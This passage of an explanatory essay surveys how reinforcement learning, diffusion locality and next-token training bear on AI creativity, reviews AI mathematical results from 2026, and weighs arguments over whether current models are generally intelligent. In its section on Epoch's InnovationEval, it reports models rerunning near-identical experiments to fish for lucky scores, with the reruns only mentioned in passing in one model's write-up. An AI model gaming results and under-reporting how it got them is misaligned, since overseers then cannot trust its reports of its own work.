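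Reinforcement learning can therefore create abilities, at least in small models, but it builds them from rare successes. Each gain can bring slightly harder problems within reach, so training can end beyond the base model's original limit. A little outside help can also supply the first successes. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 hard problems at a time, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Partly because of the teacher, pass@256 after three rounds was 9.8 points above the base models' on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

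Facts differ from skills because a model can't learn an obscure birthday through practice. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models recall facts with few attempts, but that their advantage over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. For facts, then, reinforcement learning is well described as "drawing out" what the model already knows.

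These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and usually far fewer. Leading companies train larger models for longer and on more varied tasks, so the balance between creating new ability and drawing out existing ability could be quite different. The distinction also matters less when the base model very rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it technically has the ability, but a user would reasonably call the ability new if training raised the rate to one in two.

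### How far frontier systems are still predictors

Frontier language models are first trained to predict, which gives them their broad knowledge and the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. Calling the finished models "prediction-trained" is misleading about their objective, because reinforcement learning follows. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on checkable answers the dominant way to train reasoning models after the prediction stage.

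Some claims about pure predictors apply only to base models. At a temperature of 1, a base model writes roughly what its sources would have written. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever succeeds, even if few people would write it, so a finished model need not give typical human answers or be limited to human performance.

Other claims still apply in weaker form. Frontier language models still mostly generate text token by token, so undetected errors can compound. At least in 2024, reasoning models still did worse when the right answer was improbable text. Gaps left by prediction training can also remain after reinforcement learning when the model never succeeds by chance, as in the path-finding task. Such gaps are most likely in work where success is rare and no automatic check can recognise it.

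## Whether generative models are creative

Most psychologists define creativity as producing something both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of 20 letters, which is almost certainly new (there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings) but worthless, and a copy of a famous proof, which is valuable but not new. A chess model can beat the players it learned from by avoiding their blunders, even if they could have thought of every move it plays, so beating them doesn't by itself show that it is creative.

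The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out unaided that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees has been creative in the first sense, although Greek geometers had already proved it. It is hard to establish that an idea is new to a language model, because it may appear somewhere in the trillions of tokens of text the model was trained on. Whether an idea is new in history is sometimes easier to check. If specialists have looked for a proof for decades and failed, a model that produces one can't have copied it from them.

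Some outputs are new only to the person looking at them. Someone who has never read a villanelle may find a model's attempt at one startling, while a poetry teacher has marked hundreds like it. The surprise depends on what the reader has read before, so it doesn't show that the model is original. Nobody has read the whole training set, so casual impressions of AI creativity can't rule out that an output is new only to the reader.

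### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also divided creativity by how the new idea comes about. One kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a riddle about what kind of shoes spies wear (sneakers). The joke comes from linking words that everyone already knows.

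Exploratory creativity means producing something new within existing rules. Bach's fugues follow roughly the same conventions, but each is a different piece. A model that proposes a protein unknown in nature is also creative in this sense if the protein works.

Transformational creativity changes the rules. For about 2,000 years geometers accepted Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently replaced it and got a consistent geometry in which a triangle's angles add up to less than 180 degrees. Such a triangle was impossible under the old rules, so they could not have found it by exploring within those rules.

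The boundary between exploring and transforming is less sharp than it sounds. Graham Wiggins argued in 2006 that changing a field's rules amounts to exploring the larger space of possible rules. For example, a mathematician who routinely drops axioms to see what follows would see Bolyai's geometry as one more thing to try. The distinction is still useful for judging AI, because a system can be very good at working within a field's rules and never change them.

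### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do only what people knew how to tell it to do. On this view, credit for anything original in a computer's output belongs to its programmers or, with a language model, to the people who wrote its training text.

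Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily. The view that a machine can't surprise its programmer falsely assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also doubted that people meet Lovelace's standard, since a person's original work may grow out of what they were taught. And when a machine learns, its teacher often won't know what is going on inside it.

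Turing's surprise is weak evidence on its own, because it could reflect his ignorance rather than the machine's originality. His point about learning has held up much better. In November 2026 a Claude model proved a theorem that nobody at Anthropic knew how to prove, so nobody there could have told it which steps to take. Part of the objection still holds, because people told the model what to work on.

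### Why a perfect image model would only copy

Researchers can say quite precisely where new outputs come from in diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with noise and gradually removing it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the odd fact that a model which learned this task perfectly would never produce a new picture.

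In training, every noisy picture is made by adding noise to a training picture. The best possible model therefore calculates the probability that each training picture was the source, and moves the noisy picture towards their average, weighted by those probabilities. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, that picture becomes a more probable source and gets more weight in the average. This continues until one training picture has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

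Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. Call black −1 and white +1, and suppose the noise has a variance of 1 (real systems also rescale the picture, which doesn't matter here). Then:

odds of white to black = e^(2 × sum of the noisy pixel values)

If the pixels of a noisy picture add up to 2, the odds in favour of white are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The perfect model moves every pixel towards white, including those in a dark corner. It can only produce one of the two pictures it learned from.

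Many image models use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. As a result, the adjustment to each pixel depends only on a patch around it (locality), and if the input shifts, the output shifts with it (translation equivariance).

Locality makes the feedback act separately in different parts of the picture. Suppose each pixel responds only to the 3-by-3 patch centred on it. In one patch the values add up to 2.7, so the odds favour white by e^5.4, or about 221 to 1. In a distant patch they add up to −2.7, so the odds favour black by the same amount. Each centre pixel's colour depends only on the odds for its own patch. The finished picture has both a white region and a black region, which neither training picture had.

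Kamb and Ganguli proved that each pixel in a finished mosaic equals the central pixel of whichever training patch most resembles its surroundings. In the black-and-white example, this means each pixel has to match the majority of its 3-by-3 patch. A lone white pixel on a black background breaks this rule because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A white stripe one pixel wide also breaks it, but a stripe two pixels wide is stable because six of the nine pixels in each white pixel's patch are white. With only two training pictures, the rule allows about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone in a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up.

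Position-independence alone gives only shifted copies of the training pictures. Locality alone gives mosaics in which every patch stays where it was in the original. With both, a patch from anywhere in any training picture can end up anywhere in the new one. The borders are an exception because networks usually pad the picture with zeros, which provide information about position near the edges, so corners of the new picture come from corners of old ones.

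So these models are original because they fail at their training task in a useful way. The result is combinational creativity, in Boden's terms. The theory explains the output's novelty better than its value, which comes partly from the training patches and partly from the requirement that neighbouring patches fit together.

### How well the theory predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to trained networks, then compared the finished pictures. The equations need no training, though the researchers set the patch size at each stage by measuring the networks. They tested two network designs on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. In each case, the best version of the theory had a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, where r² is roughly the share of the variation between pixels that the prediction accounts for. Predicting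 individual pictures this well is much harder than predicting that some novelty will occur.

The theory predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. The patches start large and shrink, so a network sets the rough layout before the details. Towards the end each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so pixels in one part of the picture turn into a sleeve without any information about how many sleeves there are elsewhere.

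Most commercial image generators use attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on all the others and so violates locality. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their equations with a network that had attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a perfect model that copies its training pictures. In many cases the network seemed to turn the jumble that the theory predicted into a recognisable object. The theory therefore explains a good deal of where the pixels come from but much less of why they form an object. It also doesn't cover written prompts.

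*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended the comparison to larger networks with attention. Local equations predicted these networks' pictures well, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, but only early in training. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined.

They also derived that the local equations copy a training picture when the patch of the noisy picture that each pixel responds to carries enough information to identify that training picture. With 50,000 training pictures, that takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. More training pictures, more noise or smaller patches make the source harder to identify, and the output then becomes new.

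Researchers disagree about why trained networks are local. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports the objection that locality comes from the statistics of pictures rather than the design of the network, and suggests that both contribute. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that the way training adjusts the weights matters. The patch mechanism could be right under any of these explanations. However, *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends it to data made of separate symbols and finds that locality and position-independence aren't enough to explain models that work by filling in masked symbols.

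### Planning the punchline first

Language models have a different problem. They usually write from left to right, but a good riddle has to start from its answer. The writer thinks of "sneakers" first and then looks for two things it connects, so the creative work is done before the word appears on the page.

Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a task that a computer can score. They invented a set of parents, each with several children, and trained models on triples consisting of two siblings followed by their parent. The models then had to produce new triples. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other.

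The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. Next-token training teaches the model a shortcut instead, as it did in the path-finding task. The model has both siblings in its input when it predicts the parent, so it can find the parent they share and never has to choose one in advance. It then has to learn, pair by pair, which children can follow which. With 10 parents and 50 children each, there are about 25,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared with 500 parent–child links. The model can still learn this task with the shortcut, but less efficiently.

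Training a model with two billion weights to predict several tokens at once raised its score nearly fivefold on this task and a related one. In separate experiments, much smaller models trained with text diffusion, which fills in all the tokens over several steps, scored up to five times as high as those trained to predict the next token. The models that predicted one token at a time failed mostly by reproducing their training data. Writing the answer backwards wouldn't fix this in general, because no reordering of the tokens would have helped in three of the four tasks the researchers designed.

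Nagarajan and colleagues also found an alternative to temperature. They put a meaningless random string in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. The model produced varied and original outputs even when it always chose the most probable token. The string may help by letting the model settle on one idea at the start, instead of keeping many open and choosing among them word by word, but the researchers say they don't understand why the method works.

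These tasks cover combining and exploring but not transforming, and even there they test only some of the skills that creativity requires. The study also didn't test reinforcement learning or written reasoning. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidate ideas is efficient when the number of possibilities is huge, and point out that such methods aim to improve a single answer rather than produce many different ones.

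### Comparisons with people

Psychologists often measure creative potential with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) used one such test, asking 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs.

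Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, between several language models and 100,000 people. Their test asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and software scores the list by how rarely the words occur in similar contexts. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the higher-scoring half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth did better still.

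Models' lists also resemble each other. In the same study, GPT-4 used "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, and no word was nearly as common in people's lists. The test scores one list at a time, so it can't detect this repetition. It also measures the distance between words rather than the value of an idea, and newer models' training data may include the test and advice on how to do well at it.

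The sameness carries over to what people write with the models' help. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Six hundred readers then rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than those written without them.

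Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found a similar effect when they reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments. In one, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The name was new to each of them, but only the first had come up with something new to the world. A group that wants one good idea loses little from this kind of overlap, but a field that depends on people trying different things could lose a lot. Part of the effect may come from everyone using the same model with similar prompts, which would be easier to fix than a limit on what models can produce.

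Research ideas are a harder test because specialists can judge them. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language technology researchers and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Software rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without being told who or what wrote them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

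The human researchers were not at their best, since most came up with their idea on the spot for the study. The AI system's weakness was repetition, since only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated for each topic were distinct.

Reviewers can also think an idea is new because they haven't seen the earlier work it came from. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to treat 50 AI-written research proposals as possibly plagiarised and search for their sources. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

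Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested the ideas by randomly assigning the proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from AI. From proposal to paper, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up ahead on several measures. Reviewers of a paper can see problems they would have to guess at from a proposal, such as a method that didn't help or the lack of an obvious comparison.

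The first study measured how new the ideas looked, and the second came closer to measuring their value. A model that is good at sounding original will do well in the first kind of study whether or not its ideas work. The models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed a good deal, but researchers still have the same reason to carry out ideas before judging them.

### What the mathematical results show

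Most of these difficulties don't arise in mathematics. Software can check a proof, and if a problem has been open for a long time, that is good evidence that its solution is new to the world.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, from 23 November 2026, is a useful case because specialists have described what went into it. The problem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

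determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 × 10^18 products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand operations. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the new theorem proves it. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

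*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof adapts a tool that Volker Strassen developed and uses it to split the problem into two cases. The proof handles one case with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891, and Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) calls it "the oldest trick in the book".

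This looks like combination, with a great deal of exploration to make the parts work together. The combination wasn't trivial, since the tools were available to everyone who had worked on the problem, and the best-known human programme for attacking it relied on algebraic geometry, which Anthropic's proof hardly uses. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on New Scientist, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Fortnow's account and Gur's are compatible if the ingredients were mostly known but the way of combining them was new.

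OpenAI released its own AI-written proof about four hours later. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques, a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization. Perhaps any sufficiently wide search could have found this combination. Or perhaps models that learn from the same literature tend to search it in the same way, as with the toy castles.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the version that software checked, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. People contributed the question, the definitions that make it precise, and the tools, but much less to the proof itself.

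The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof of 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models. A person took part in the search, so the result shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. We can't tell from this credit who had which idea, so we can't say how creative the model was on its own.

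The invariant subspace problem was different because the answer was a counterexample. An operator transforms the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space within it whose points the operator always keeps inside that smaller space. For instance, a rotation in three dimensions leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026 that an internal Anthropic model had constructed an operator with no such subspace, in a five-page paper, and that the company's researchers had confirmed the argument. The result is a clear case of exploration because it is a new object of a familiar kind, built under familiar rules. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators on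 other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier.

Counterexamples, which can turn up in a broad search without much insight, were a minority of AI's results in two counts. Among results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of those from AI, against a quarter of those from people over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI published on 6 October.

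OpenAI's batch also contains some of the best direct evidence of combination. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick: he takes a method from the study of how systems behave over long periods and applies it to questions about the curvature of spaces. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use the trick, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer invented this use of the trick, so he is unlikely to be impressed just because it was new to him.

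The batch came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Almost every result came from one AI agent responding to one prompt, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A person therefore had little opportunity to steer the model towards the answer, though people had chosen the problems.

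None of these results is clearly transformational, because each settles an existing question in its original terms. But a proof can contain an idea that later reorganises a field, and it usually takes years to find out. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers once they understood them. If some of those ideas change how people do mathematics, the case for transformation will be much stronger.

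### Inventing a method

The results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval are less favourable. It tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, with no internet access. Neither had seen the paper on that technique. The models had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

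Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the two methods after equal training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

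Lack of originality can't be the whole explanation. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human technique in training and still didn't match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. If a model can't get a known idea to work, the test is weak evidence of whether it could have had the idea itself.

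The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Epoch compared them with a paper that people had published because it succeeded, and left out the many human researchers who, with the same budget, would presumably have produced nothing as good. A single technique is a small sample, and Epoch plans to repeat the test with others.

Even with these allowances, the contrast with mathematics is striking, most likely because mathematics gives faster and clearer feedback. A proof checker rejects a wrong step immediately and with very little computation, whereas a training experiment takes hours, costs money and gives noisy results, so a useless idea can look good by luck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes research as a whole from tasks whose success is easy to verify, where agents have made progress.

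*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a more favourable example, a system called The AI Scientist that chose ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. One of the papers passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. This is good evidence that a system can complete the whole research process. Because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, it is only weak evidence that the paper's idea was worthwhile.

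ARC Prize intends ARC-AGI-4 to test invention more directly. The difficulty will be to score an idea that the designers hadn't thought of.

### Finding a problem worth stating

Every mathematical result above began with a problem that a person had stated. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to questions from one man, Paul Erdős, who left hundreds. The same is true of a computer science result from November, a faster way to find the network of least total weight connecting a set of points. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song say, in a passage Aaronson quotes, that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", but the problem had been open for decades.

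A stated problem has a definite target and usually a clear standard for success, and experts' interest in it is evidence that a solution would be valuable. Someone looking for a new problem has none of this. Unanswered questions are easy to generate, such as whether the billionth prime contains more sevens than threes, but nearly all of them are worthless, and the skill is in recognising the few whose answers would matter.

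No software can quickly check whether a question is a good one. Valiant's question turned out to be good because of what people learned over the next 47 years while trying to answer it. Reinforcement learning has little feedback to use when judging a question takes decades. Developers could train models to imitate experts' opinions of questions, but that would tend to reward questions similar to those people already ask.

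There is some evidence that finding problems is a separate skill from solving them in people. In a study from the 1960s and 70s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students two tables of objects and asked them to arrange some and draw them. Students who handled more of the objects and kept changing the arrangement produced drawings that experts rated as more original. Several years later, those students were more likely to have succeeded as artists. The sample is small, but all the students could draw, and the more successful ones seem to have differed in how they decided what to draw.

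AI systems already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes projects in which AI proposes and tests its own ideas, but adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. People may keep those roles out of caution or habit as much as because AI lacks the ability. But METR failed to get useful evaluation designs from models, which suggests that a lack of ability is at least part of the reason.

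A direct test would be simple but slow. Researchers could publish unlabeled problems, some posed by models and some by people, and count how many of each kind mathematicians were still working on ten years later.

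## The arguments that current models are, or are not, generally intelligent

At a press briefing before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

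Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had made a similar claim in March and dismissed AGI as a goal in August. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to check it but not to think it false.

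Neither man named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. For some older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Other proposals require a body, such as the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

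Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to bring explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. But this only tests whether people expect growth, and a system could meet most definitions of AGI years before companies reorganised themselves around it.

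### The case that AGI is already here

The most careful argument for AGI appeared in Nature seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four of them work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, so it can't require anything that individual people lack.
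2. It therefore doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability. It doesn't require a human-like mind either, since we would call an alien intelligent if it solved our problems by radio.
3. It does require breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, and we should judge machines the same way.
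5. Current language models do things for which we would credit a person with general intelligence, and general intelligence is the best explanation of them.

In an account for the university, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no one achieves. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

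### What the Turing test result shows

For the first level, they could draw on a Turing test result from March 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature piece). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the program was GPT-4.5, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time.

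The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang. When they gave it only basic instructions, its success rate fell to 36%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, had a success rate of 23%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 21%.

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the character, so the 37-point difference can't reflect a difference in intelligence. And nobody thinks ELIZA is as capable as GPT-4o. The test rewards seeming ordinary, so it is a poor measure of breadth, but the result is good evidence that a language model can hold a casual conversation, which is all the first level requires.

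### Whether individual people are the right standard

The first three steps seem reasonable, but the Nature piece is inconsistent about how much breadth general intelligence requires. Several philosophers raised this in comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that language models have no body, Chen and colleagues reply that the objection reflects a bias towards humans, even though their own definition uses humans as the standard.

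"Almost everything a human can do" is also a much higher standard than "as broad as some individual human". The second standard allows large gaps, since an intelligent person may know no chemistry. But we excuse that gap partly because the person could learn chemistry, so comparing a model with an individual person is fair only if the model can also learn what it doesn't know.

In February 2026, the argument in Nature that current models are generally intelligent was doubtful. A month later, ARC Prize released a set of games that come without instructions, and the best model scored 0.5% on games that members of the public could finish. Working out an unfamiliar situation is a large part of what we mean by general intelligence, and the models' results on olympiad and PhD-level problems had not revealed how bad they were at it. By September, Astra had closed most of the gap between models and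 people on these games. The argument is therefore considerably stronger now than when it was published.

Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues accept that models act only when a user starts a task, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had answered every question correctly, even without starting anything. This reply is fair if general intelligence means competence. Current systems also set themselves smaller goals during long tasks, as any agent must, even though a person chose the task.

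Their reply about hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is weaker. They say that people misremember things too, but two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how safely anyone can rely on them. One commenter pointed out that a professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, and that we could check whether the professor's mistakes cluster there. The commenter thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable by comparison. This goes too far, since prediction training rewards accurate probabilities, but the confidence a finished model expresses in words may not match those probabilities.

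### When good answers are weak evidence

The fourth step, judging machines by behaviour, has attracted the most criticism. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass a Turing test of fixed length without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into the time. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block argued that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though its conversation is excellent, because all the intelligence came from the programmers.

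So behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. It can still be good evidence, because nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn:

possible conversations after 30 turns = 1,000^30 = 10^90

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. That is enough to store a great many facts and phrases, but not nearly enough to store every conversation the model can handle, so it has to work out most of its replies.

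Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, considers the size of the table irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, he argues, we can't assume such a system has to be enormous, and language models show that it doesn't. He is right that we can't assume this, but using language models as evidence presupposes that they are unintelligent, which is the question. We are so sure that Block's machine is unintelligent because someone else worked out every answer beforehand. A language model's compactness rules that out, though it doesn't prove that the model is intelligent.

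The novelty of a task matters for the same reason. A model that passes a bar exam may have seen thousands of similar questions with answers, so it could get a long way by something like looking them up. No model could have stored a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had one. An answer is better evidence of intelligence when the system could have copied less of it, and when the system has to handle a wider range of problems with limited storage.

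Maudlin's other point is stronger. We normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but if we knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, when a person answers well, we know that they have a human brain and aren't reading from a phone, and it isn't bias to use that knowledge.

Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation and recognise a patient they met yesterday, so examiners don't test for either. Passing the exam doesn't show that a model can do these things, so the same score can justify a broader conclusion about a person than about a model. This is a reason to test models on more things, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

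### Known mechanisms and good imitations

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between human minds and language models altogether. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for human behaviour because we don't fully understand how our minds produce it, whereas engineers built language models, and the models' operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

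No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same standard, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that we got the concept of intelligence from humans, so human intelligence needs no further proof. Even so, an explanation at one level rarely excludes an explanation at another. For example, Deep Blue was good at chess, even though its transistors account for every move it made.

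The letter also overstates what engineers know. "Optimising token prediction" describes how most of the training adjusts the weights but doesn't explain how the finished weights produce a proof. Leon Bergen says of the people who build these systems, "we do not understand why we were successful".

A better objection, from Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, is that it is circular to build a system with a test in mind and then judge it by the same test. Turing and his successors in the philosophy of mind took intelligent behaviour as a sign of intelligence, but companies now design models to produce that behaviour.

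This argument is convincing where a score depends on somebody's impression. A model that learned from people's ratings has had practice at impressing people, so its impressive manner is weak evidence of the abilities behind it. The argument is much less convincing where the score depends on something else. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His contrasting examples are comforting a lonely person and writing about police brutality, where producing the right words may not be the whole task.

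The philosopher Edward Feser objects to any definition of intelligence by behaviour. He thinks a machine that perfectly imitated understanding still wouldn't understand, just as technology indistinguishable from magic still wouldn't be magic. Whether his argument works depends on the property being imitated. A perfect imitation of a diamond isn't a diamond, because a diamond has to be made of carbon, but a machine that perfectly imitates adding up a bill does add it up. Broad competence is more like the second case, so Feser's objection mainly counts against the further claim that models understand what they are doing.

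### Arguments that AGI is impossible

Some critics go further and argue that no computer could ever be generally intelligent. Ada Lovelace held an early, related view that machines can't originate anything.

In 1961, John Lucas used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the human mind is more than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and lets a computer check proofs, there is a true statement about numbers that the axioms can't prove. Lucas claimed that a person can nevertheless see that the statement is true. But we can see this only if we know that the axioms are consistent, and with complicated axioms we often don't. We can prove that if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true, but a machine working from the same axioms can prove that too.

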